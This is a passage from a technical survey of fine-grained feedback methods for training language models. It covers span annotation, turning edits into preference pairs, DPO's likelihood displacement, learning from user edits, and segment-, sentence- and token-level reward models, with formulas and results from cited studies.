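Annotators can't mark a missing fact in the answer, and better guidelines or smaller units won't change that. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives formulas that show why. Let $C(y)$ be the set of claims in an answer and $F^*(q)$ the set of correct facts that a good answer to question $q$ should contain:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|C(y)|}\sum_{c \in C(y)} \mathbb{1}[c \text{ is true}], \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|F^*(q)|}\sum_{f \in F^*(q)} \mathbb{1}[f \in C(y)]$$

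Annotators can estimate precision by marking false claims. They need $F^*(q)$ to estimate recall, and it depends on the question, not on the answer they are marking. If a good answer about the Eiffel Tower must give the year 1889 and mention the radio antenna, the example answer has a recall of zero, although three of its four sentences are true. Rewarding detail doesn't solve the problem because, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out, a model can raise both its accuracy and its level of detail with true statements that have little to do with the question.

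Omissions are hard to label consistently even in translation, where the source text shows everything the translation should contain. ESA annotators mark missing content with a special tag, because ESA's designers wanted a protocol that would also work for audio and video sources. In the ESA data that Almaghout and colleagues studied, agreement on this tag was only 0.20, less than half the figure for spans in general. In the MQM data, agreement on omissions was 0.36, about the same as for mistranslations, though the two datasets cover different languages and translations.

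Wu and colleagues gave their workers something close to $F^*(q)$. Workers saw a human-written answer as well as the passages, and were told to count background information as missing only if it appeared in both. The 85% agreement on completeness therefore depended partly on a reference answer that most projects don't have. Without one, each worker would have to decide what a complete answer includes, and their disagreements would probably be more like those over whole responses.

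A checklist is a substitute that takes less work. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a method that lists the information each question calls for and uses coverage of the list as a reward. Writing the list takes effort, but annotators can reuse it for every answer to the same question. Kasner and colleagues recommend combining spans with another method when omissions or overall style matter.

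## Turning corrections into preference pairs

An editor can add a missing fact as easily as correct a wrong one, and the original and edited texts form a preference pair without a separate comparison. How useful these pairs are depends on who makes the edits and how the training loss treats two nearly identical texts.

### Who makes the edits

The most direct method is to pay an annotator to rewrite the faulty text. For *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts with expert corrections, 25 editors earned about $20 an hour. For each response, they read the prompt, checked facts where necessary, corrected errors, improved the style and proofread the result. A lead editor then checked their work. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of the text, and editors could skip a response that needed no changes or too many. A preference dataset collected under these rules would leave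 out both the best and the worst responses. Rewrites also don't show why the editor made each change, unless the editor marks the faults first, as Wu and colleagues' workers did.

Annotators do less work if they only mark the faults and a model writes the corrections. Their time is then almost the whole cost. But the edits leave out any fault that the model can't repair. If an annotator marks "1899" as false without giving the right date, the model must have learned the date in training or be able to find it in a source.

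Users also edit drafts in ordinary use, for example when they correct an email before sending it. The developer doesn't pay for these edits, and users have their own reasons to get them right, but they leave errors that they don't notice or don't need to fix. According to *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026), real logs mix corrections and implicit preferences with irrelevant noise, and some sessions end with the first response. An accepted draft and an abandoned one may therefore look the same in the log, because neither has an edit.

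### Marks from people, rewrites from a model

The most detailed study of the second method is by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. They sampled pairs of long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The questions called for reasoning or judgment about a Yelp review, news article, Wikipedia page or research paper. In a pilot, three annotators marked 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into checklists of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then marked spans they liked or disliked in both answers of each pair, ticked reasons for each span, and picked the better answer.

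The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones, an average of 4.7 disliked spans per response. The spans total about 115,000 words, or roughly 80 words each, so annotators usually marked passages rather than single errors. They could also report omissions by using the checklist to mark a passage as incomplete or lacking useful detail.

The same Llama model then rewrote each response. Its prompt included the source document and all of one annotator's marks and reasons, with instructions to fix the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. After each fix, the model wrote out the whole response again. The researchers used edit distance to find sequences in which a step changed more than it should, and had the model redo those sequences. A response with five disliked spans becomes a chain of six texts, and each text forms an edit pair with the next. The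 277 responses produced 1,303 edit pairs.

With outliers removed, annotators spent an average of 455 seconds on a pair of responses with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only picked the better one. Marking spans and ticking reasons therefore added only 9%. Most of the time probably went into reading, because the questions were hard and the answers long. The study didn't time annotators marking a single response, or marking spans without ticking reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues count about ten training pairs for each pair of responses but warn against simply counting pairs, and that warning applies to any budget based on these times.

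All four annotators labelled the same 100 items. Their kappa was 0.47 on which response was better, but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement on spans and reasons isn't real disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might well endorse one another's marks. Having annotators accept or reject their colleagues' marks would test this. Missed faults also do less harm in edit pairs than in a classifier's training data, where unmarked text counts as correct. Unmarked text usually appears on both sides of an edit pair, so the pair doesn't label it as good or bad.

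The researchers then trained the Llama model on different kinds of pairs. Ordinary pairs had two sampled responses, while the other kinds paired the original response with its first edit, the original with the full rewrite, or each step with the next. Four people compared the trained models' answers to 40 new questions, and a model judge compared their answers to 138. The table gives each model's Elo rating, with a 95% interval for the difference between that rating and the rating of the model trained on all stepwise edits.

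| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from best | Elo, model judge | Difference from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Imitation of full rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ordinary pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
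| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Stepwise edits, sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 | – |

A lead of $d$ Elo points corresponds to a win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so the 169-point gap between stepwise edits and ordinary pairs means the stepwise model would win about 73% of comparisons. The interval for this gap excludes zero for both kinds of judge, though only barely for people. Only the model judge's ratings show a clear difference between stepwise edits and first edits, and neither set of ratings shows one between stepwise edits and full rewrites. The human results come from 263 comparisons across 21 pairings of models, or about 12 per pairing, which is too few to detect small differences.

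A sample of 277 stepwise edits scored almost as well as all 1,303, so having more pairs made little difference. The sample also scored higher than 277 first edits, perhaps because its edits came from all parts of the response.

Some of the gain over ordinary pairs could come from other differences in training. The models trained on edits started from a version of Llama that had already learned to imitate the full rewrites, while the model trained on ordinary pairs started from the original Llama. Imitation didn't raise the rating by itself, but it may have made the later training more effective. The researchers also used validation data to choose the loss for each method, and chose DPO for ordinary pairs and APO-down for all the edit pairs. They ran the comparison on one 8-billion-parameter model, and CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method would improve frontier models.

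The study also lacks a version in which Llama revises its answers without human marks. That comparison would show how much of the gain came from the annotators and how much from letting the model revise with the source document available.

### What a stronger editor adds

In CH-Wang's study, the model being trained wrote its own corrections, so it couldn't learn from a stronger editor's writing. Other studies use a stronger model as the editor, which makes their gains harder to interpret. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, took the rejected responses from an existing preference dataset and had Claude-2, then one of Anthropic's leading models, improve them with as few changes as possible. They used the pairs to train a reward model that scores every token, and averaged the token scores $r_t$ to get a score for the text:

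$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

If the edit doesn't change the length, and the unchanged tokens get the same scores in both texts, those scores cancel in the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss then depends only on the changed tokens, so in the Eiffel answer, training pushes the score of "1889" above that of "1899". In practice, the scores of unchanged tokens after the date are only approximately equal, because they depend on the date.

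Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and had Claude compare its answers with those of an OpenAI model. LLaMA's win rate was 46.5% with ordinary preference data, 51.2% with the edited data and a single reward per response, and 51.6% with the edited data and token rewards. Almost all of the gain came with the edited data. Token rewards added 0.4 points, well within the 1.8-point margin of error, but they halved the time PPO needed.

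The two texts in each pair were more alike in the new data than in the old, and Claude-2 had written the preferred ones. A reward model can learn to recognize Claude's style from such pairs, and a Claude judge may favor the same style. A fair control would pair each rejected response with a fresh answer by Claude-2.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a control of this kind in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They built several datasets from 32,000 prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one, GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answer. In another, it wrote a new answer without seeing Llama's. In a third, it judged which of two Llama answers was better. The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints during training.

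| Preferred text | Change with DPO | Change with the best loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | −6.9 | +0.5 |
| The better of two Llama answers | +0.6 | +1.6 |

Using a stronger model to write the responses is not enough, since the same model's fresh answers helped much less than its revisions. But with DPO, the revisions did worse than ordinary pairs of Llama answers, so their advantage depended on the loss. On a later version of the benchmark, the revisions had the same lead with the best loss and did about as well as the ordinary pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval, which uses a model judge, ordinary pairs gave the largest gain.

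The revisions weren't very small. The original and revised texts shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two separate Llama answers and 24% for a Llama answer and one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. In an example from the paper, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three but also adds a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital, so training on that pair rewards both changes.

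Neither study tests a weaker editor. CH-Wang's results suggest that a model can benefit from its own rewrites when people mark what to fix, but without those marks the editor also has to find the faults.

### Corrections by human editors

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators corrected hallucinations in about 1,400 responses from Muffin, an open model that answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

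Yu and colleagues divide the differences between two ordinary responses into those people care about, superficial features that happen to accompany them, and random variation in wording. A correction leaves most of the text unchanged, so the original and corrected responses differ much less in the last two ways. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), a later paper on hallucinations in image descriptions, similarly argues that one reward per response is too coarse, because the false content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful answer.

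To concentrate training on the corrections, Yu and colleagues replaced the log-probability of a response in DPO with a weighted average. Write $y_c$ for the tokens in corrected segments and $y_u$ for the unchanged ones:

$$\frac{1}{|y_u| + \gamma|y_c|}\Big[\sum_{t \in y_u} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in y_c} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

They set $\gamma$ to 5. In an 80-token response with 10 corrected tokens, this raises the weight of the corrected part from 12.5% to 42%.

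The share of responses with at least one hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5% on a test of 146 items. Half of this fall came from fine-tuning Muffin on an existing set of human answers to questions about images, which brought the rate to 65.1%. The other half came from the corrections. With plain DPO instead of the weighted version, the rate was 57.5%, a difference of only three responses, so the corrections probably mattered more than the weighting.

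In another test, 200 corrections worked about as well as 2,200 ranked pairs from a different project. The two datasets had different annotators and responses, so the unit of feedback may not fully explain why so many fewer corrections were needed.

Improving prose is more subjective than correcting hallucinations. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models to judge writing quality, using experts' edited versions as the preferred texts. It also trained a model on the edits themselves to find weak spans, suggest changes and combine them into a new paragraph. A reward model then picked the best of several edited paragraphs. In a test on fiction, non-fiction and marketing texts, the reward models' scores correlated with experts' judgments.

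### What DPO does with nearly identical texts

In an edit pair, the words before the first change cancel out of the DPO loss. If the texts first differ at position $k$, what remains of the difference is

$$h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) = \sum_{t \ge k} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_{t \ge k} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

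Both versions of the Eiffel answer contain the words "until 1909", but they come after "1889" in one and "1899" in the other. DPO therefore raises the probability of "1909" after the right date and lowers it after the wrong one, although no annotator objected to that word. Because the two contexts are similar, these updates largely, but not completely, offset each other.

Every remaining token has the same weight in the loss. If an edit changes one token and 60 shared tokens follow, the two sums together contain 122 terms, and only two of them concern the date. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, call this *gradient dilution*. They studied models that extract structured records from text, where a right and a wrong answer may differ in only one label among many lines of formatting.

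### When the preferred text loses probability

DPO's loss depends on the texts' log-probabilities only through the difference between them, so it can fall while both texts become less likely. Suppose the preferred text has a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −11, and training moves them to −14 and −20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, although the model is now about 55 times less likely to write the preferred text. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. Whether it is harmful depends on which other texts gain the lost probability.

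In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The cause lies in how a model represents words. Each word has an output vector $W$, and Razin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, training changes the log-probability of another word $z$ at a rate proportional to

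$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle$$

plus a constant that is the same for all those words. A simplified version uses one number per word. Let "Yes" be 1, "No" −1 and "Never" −1.5. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +0.5, which points towards "Yes". "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share.

The same thing happened with whole responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. An editor who polishes the wording of a refusal also creates a pair in which both responses are refusals.

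To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the two texts. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred text and $b$ the same sum for the rejected text. Their score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle a, b \rangle - \langle a, a \rangle$$

The preferred response lost more probability in pairs with higher scores. A small edit leaves $b$ close to $a$, so the score is close to zero, its maximum when the two vectors have the same length. This suggests that edit pairs are at risk of this loss, though most pairs in the study's datasets were separately written responses, not edits. For the same reason, the study's finding that edit distance didn't predict displacement is weak evidence about pairs that differ by a few words.

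Other work links displacement to similarity. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a preferred text also made lightly edited copies of it more likely. In an edit pair, the rejected text is such a copy, so lowering its probability may also lower that of the preferred text. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test data as well as on the training pairs.

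### Losses for similar pairs

Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length. That isn't much help for a dataset of edits, where similarity is the purpose. A common alternative is to add a term that rewards the model for writing the preferred text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

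This also prevented the fall in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. DPO-Positive, one of the losses that CH-Wang and colleagues tried, adds a penalty only when the preferred text becomes less likely than it was under the frozen copy of the model. TAB-PO adds a similar term for individual tokens in the preferred text, but only where the model isn't confident enough.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instead control the direction in which each probability moves. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta h_\theta(y_w)$ and $\beta h_\theta(y_l)$. Their two losses are

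$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one, which makes sense if the preferred text is better than the model's usual output. If the model's usual output is already better, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-down, which lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected text's more. In their experiments, APO-zero worked best with GPT-4-turbo's revisions.

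CH-Wang's validation tests favored APO-down for every kind of edit pair. Llama had written those corrections itself and had already learned to imitate the full rewrites, so the preferred texts were probably no better than its usual answers. APO-down also lowers the probability of the opening shared by both texts in an edit pair, because the opening cancels in $r_w - r_l$ but not in the term $\sigma(r_w)$. APO-down's good results suggest that a fall in the preferred text's probability isn't always harmful.

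Another approach is to give more weight to the changed tokens. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds these tokens by edit distance and weights them during training according to the model's confidence in them. This addresses dilution, but it doesn't by itself stop the preferred text from losing probability.

Developers can also avoid the problem by training a separate reward model on the edit pairs, as Xu and colleagues did. This training changes the reward model's scores but doesn't directly lower the policy's probability of any text.

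Another option is not to train on the rejected text at all. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions about how a model should reason, such as to think in Chinese but answer in English. An editor (a script or another model) found the first place where the reasoning broke the instruction and replaced an average of fewer than two tokens. The model then continued from there, and the editor made further edits if necessary. Qwen3-32B followed 13% of the instructions before training, 87% after training on the edited tokens alone, and only 40% after training on the full text of the same runs.

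This is strong evidence for concentrating training on the edit, because both versions used the same texts. The version trained on edits was also penalized for drifting from the original model in the unedited parts, which may have contributed to the result. It is usually easy to check whether a model is thinking in Chinese, so the edits were probably more reliable than corrections of facts or style would be. Yakovleva and colleagues leave testing DPO on the same edits to future work.

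### Learning from users' own edits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single user edit can provide three kinds of training signal. The edited text is an example to imitate, the original and edited versions form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a cost to reduce. This cost measures the user's effort rather than the importance of the correction. For example, correcting the year in the Eiffel answer changes one word, while adding the missing reason changes several.

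Their theory rests on an assumption about how users edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi_\star$ be the ideal policy. The assumption is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy is four times as likely to write "1889" as "1899", users must be four times as likely to change "1899" to "1889" as to make the reverse change. Edit pairs therefore obey the Bradley-Terry model, which justifies training on them with DPO.

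A second assumption is that a user has at least some probability $\gamma$ of producing the ideal response in a single edit. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing then leaves at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the original distance from the ideal policy. With $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, as much as 90% of the distance may remain. A model trained to imitate the edited texts can keep this error no matter how many edits it is trained on. The guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on $\gamma$, because DPO uses only the direction of the change, but the guarantee does require the data to cover the relevant responses well.

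The researchers tested this with a language model simulating the user. Each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as a brief style with bullet points. Thorough users edited drafts to fit all their preferences, while partial users edited for only some. The models trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, and a thorough user then edited their new drafts. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

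| Training method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edit pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and imitation together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models in use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

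As the theory predicts, imitation did worse when users made only partial edits, and DPO didn't. But with thorough users, DPO made the summaries worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or together with imitation, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers tried many settings and cut off long repetitions. CH-Wang and colleagues also saw DPO training on stepwise edits break down badly in some cases. Adding imitation to DPO helped greatly with summaries, but for emails with users who made partial edits, the combination did worse than DPO alone. The method in the last row uses new edits to learn which model to use, so it doesn't rely on a single training method.

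*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) paired machine translations with versions that people had corrected. Before training, the model did not strongly favor the corrected versions, as measured by average log-probability. For English to German, training the model to imitate the corrections made it favor them in the training data but not in new examples. After training with preference losses related to DPO, it favored the correction in 68% of new examples.

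Simulated users are more consistent than real ones. A real user may accept a weak draft because they don't have time to fix it, or delete a correct paragraph because the email is too long. If people make a certain kind of change for reasons unrelated to quality, the balance assumption fails, and collecting more edits won't correct the resulting bias.

### Checking that edits are improvements

In most edit datasets, nobody compares the edited text with the original. Xu and colleagues say they assume that edits improve the response. CH-Wang and colleagues doubt that every step in their chains does, because a partly revised text may be inconsistent in style or goals. For example, if an answer twice gives the year as 1899 instead of 1889 and the first step corrects only one of them, the dataset labels the contradictory text as better than the consistent but wrong original. Pairing the original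 with the full rewrite avoids this problem. That is a reason to prefer it when faults depend on one another, especially since CH-Wang and colleagues' results don't show a clear advantage for stepwise pairs.

An expert's edit isn't always the best one. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), people often preferred model-edited paragraphs over the unedited versions, and sometimes over paragraphs edited by professional writers. Models did best at simplifying overwritten prose. One changed "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" to "he remained confused". Some readers will prefer the edit and others the original, so the preference label for an edit depends on taste as much as a label for whole responses does.

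Dataset builders can check a sample of pairs by showing both versions to new annotators in random order, without saying which is the edit. The share who choose the original is an estimate of label noise, though for style changes it also includes differences of taste. Annotators need access to the facts, or they may prefer a fluent but false correction. For stepwise edits, the sample should include intermediate versions as well as the first and last, because some steps can make the text worse even if the final version is better.

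## Getting finer rewards from coarser labels

Labelling steps, marking spans and writing corrections all add work for each response. A developer who already has preferences between whole responses can skip that work and train a model to estimate how much each part of a response contributed to the preference. The estimates provide a dense reward without new labels, but no annotator has confirmed them.

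### Training a segment reward model

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, trained a reward model for short segments using only response preferences. Their method cuts each response where the next token is hard to predict. If a language model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ at some position, its uncertainty there is the entropy

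$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase, where the preceding words make the next one easy to predict, and high where a new phrase begins. The method starts a new segment wherever entropy exceeds 1.75. Cutoffs that worked well produced segments of about three to seven words.

The reward model then gives each segment a score $r_j$, based on the prompt and the text up to that point. The average of the $n$ segment scores becomes the score of the response, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the two averages:

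$$e(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(e(y_w) - e(y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the preferred answer's segments score 2, 1 and 0, and the rejected answer's score −1, 0 and 1. The averages are 1 and 0, and the loss is 0.31. Because every segment has the same weight in the average, the loss pushes all three scores in the preferred answer up equally. The model can learn to tell good segments from bad ones only because it scores many responses with the same parameters, so a phrase that appears more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones has its score pushed up more often than down.

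Averaging also assumes that people judge an answer by the average quality of its segments. One false date may decide an annotator's choice, even though it barely changes the average score of a long answer. Taking the minimum instead would treat an answer as only as good as its worst segment. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at examples from their data, and advise choosing a rule to suit the task.

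### Many splits fit the same preference

Suppose an annotator compares two short answers about the Eiffel Tower and prefers A:

> A: It opened in 1889. Paris kept it as a radio antenna.
>
> B: It opened in 1899. Paris later decided to keep it.

The table shows three ways to divide the credit among the sentences.

| Split | A, date | A, reason | B, date | B, reason | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
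| Only the date matters | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the reason matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Credit for the false date | −2 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

All three splits have a loss of 0.31, so training on this preference favors none of them, even though the last one rewards the false date and penalizes the right one. Adding any amount to one sentence's score and subtracting it from another's in the same answer leaves the loss unchanged.

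More data rules out some ways of dividing the credit among an answer's features. If another pair differs only in the date, a model that ignores dates will predict a tie and fit the label badly. But no number of comparisons can separate features that always occur together. If every answer with the right date also gives the reason, the model's design and starting weights determine how it divides the credit between the two, so the division is partly a guess.

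Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, describe an extreme case. They define the credit for sentence $c_i$ as the change in score that it causes:

$$\hat r_i = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

If the sentences have equal weights, their credits add up to a multiple of $r(x,y) - r(x)$, because every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The term $r(x)$ also cancels, since both answers share the prompt. The loss then places no constraint on the intermediate scores, and the sentence model is just an ordinary response model. Qiu and colleagues tested this version, and it scored 78.00 on RewardBench, the same as the ordinary model. They avoided the problem by having the model learn a weight for each sentence.

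*S2T-RLHF* calls it ill-posed to derive token rewards directly from one response score, and warns that very fine splits can amplify label noise. The method sets each sentence's share of the score by replacing the sentence with alternatives and measuring how the score of the complete response changes. These changes reflect what the reward model has learned about each sentence, which may differ from what the annotator had in mind.

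### How much the finer rewards help

Yin and colleagues trained reward models for different units on the same preference data and used each one in PPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against a reference model on AlpacaEval.

| Unit that receives a reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.9% | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
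| Sentence | 25.6% | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| Token | 27.8% | 22.5% | 23.8% |

Segments did best with all three models. The "sentences" in this test were often only clauses, because the researchers also split the text at commas and colons.

In a further test with Phi-3-mini, the researchers averaged the segment scores and gave the result as a single reward for the whole response. The win rate was 27.2%, almost the same as with the ordinary reward model. The gain therefore probably came from placing rewards within the response, rather than from the segment model judging whole responses better.

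The reverse combination, in which the ordinary reward model scored segments, had a win rate of 14.4%, lower than before PPO. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues' model won 76.5% of comparisons against one trained by scoring sentences with an ordinary reward model. A reward model trained only on complete responses scores unfinished ones unreliably, so developers shouldn't simply use its scores from partway through a response.

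The gain from segments also depended on how Yin and colleagues processed the rewards. PPO needs rewards on a stable scale, but segment scores vary with their position in the response, so they rescaled each score using the mean and standard deviation expected at its position. With simpler rescaling or none, the win rate was only 17% to 20%, so rescaling mattered more than the choice of unit. They also spread each segment's reward evenly over its tokens. Without this step, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 26.0%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 34.0% to 39.1%.

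Qiu and colleagues also used the same data and training settings for all their reward models. On RewardBench, their sentence model scored 80.72, compared with 78.00 for the response model and 76.37 for a token model. The benefit for the trained policy is less clear. Answers from the policy trained on sentence rewards won 58.5% of comparisons with answers from a policy trained on response rewards, but only 51.4% after adjustment for length. With 805 prompts, 51.4% is too close to 50% to show an improvement.

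### Rewards from probability ratios

DPO gives each token an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, without a separate scoring model. For example, if training raises the probability of "1889" after "It opened in" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "1899" from 0.2 to 0.1, then with $\beta = 0.1$ their implicit rewards are +0.07 and −0.07.

Because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, the possible next tokens can't all have positive rewards. If the preference data fixed the relative rewards of all possible responses, this constraint would leave only one way to split a response's reward among its tokens. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the split remains uncertain.

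ImplicitPRM scores each step by adding up the implicit rewards within it, using only labels for whole solutions. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), known as PRIME, uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. It keeps updating the implicit reward model with the policy's new solutions and their final-answer labels, so it needs no step labels.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compared implicit rewards with an ordinary reward model on the same preference pairs. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary model identified the preferred response 92.6% of the time from the complete texts, but only 51.1% of the time, close to guessing, from the first half of each. The implicit rewards were more accurate at the halfway point, at 79.8%, but less accurate on complete responses, at 84.4%.

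Nikulkov's own method avoids most of this trade-off. It adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss, which pull the score at each token towards the final score and towards the score at the next token. Under ideal conditions, the score after $k$ tokens becomes the expected final score given the text so far:

$$r(x, y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le k}\big]$$

A token's credit is the change in this expectation. In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 belongs, and the score drops sharply at the 10. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached 84.7% at the halfway point and 92.5% on complete responses.

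Defining credit as a change in expected reward removes the ambiguity in principle, because only one split satisfies the definition for a given reward and way of continuing the text. But a mistake that the model usually corrects later will receive only a small penalty, as with step labels from sampled continuations.

To test how well such scores locate errors, Nikulkov trained a version on mathematical solutions with only final-answer labels. It scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, while ImplicitPRM scored 43.2 with the same data and base model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels scored 56.5 in the Qwen team's tests. That model had a different base, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that inferred credit still misses many errors that a model would learn to find from step labels.

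Better scores within a response didn't lead to a better policy either. Nikulkov used the new model in PPO both as the reward model and as the starting point for value estimates. A model judge preferred the resulting answers 33.7% of the time and the baseline's 34.3%. The practical benefit was a 27% drop in peak memory use when one unchanged network did both jobs.

### Projecting rubric verdicts onto tokens

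To find the words behind each rubric verdict, *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) adds a second model, the discriminator, which estimates how relevant each token is to each requirement. If requirement $k$ has a verdict $s_k$ of 1 when met and −1 when not, and token $t$ has relevance $p_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1, the token's reward is

$$r_{k,t} = s_k\, p_{k,t}$$

The method subtracts the mean of these rewards within the response and divides by their standard deviation. It then averages over requirements and adds half of the result to the usual GRPO credit.

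Suppose a ten-token answer fails the requirement to give the right year, and the discriminator gives "1899" a relevance of 0.9 and every other token zero. After standardization, "1899" scores −3 and each other token +0.33. If this is the only answer in a group of four that fails, its GRPO credit is −1.73. Adding half of each token's score gives −3.23 for "1899" and −1.57 for the rest. The correct words are still penalized, but only about half as much as the false date.

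The researchers compared this method with reinforcement learning on rubric scores for whole responses, using the same training prompts. Across three small models, the share of prompts with every requirement met rose by an average of 2.50 points, and the share of individual requirements met rose by 1.64 points. The discriminator added 8.5% to the computing time.

However, the discriminator learned from passages that a strong language model had marked as relevant to each requirement, and the baseline had no such data. The gain therefore can't be attributed to better use of response-level verdicts alone. It shows that a modest set of machine-made span labels can train a helper model that works on new responses.

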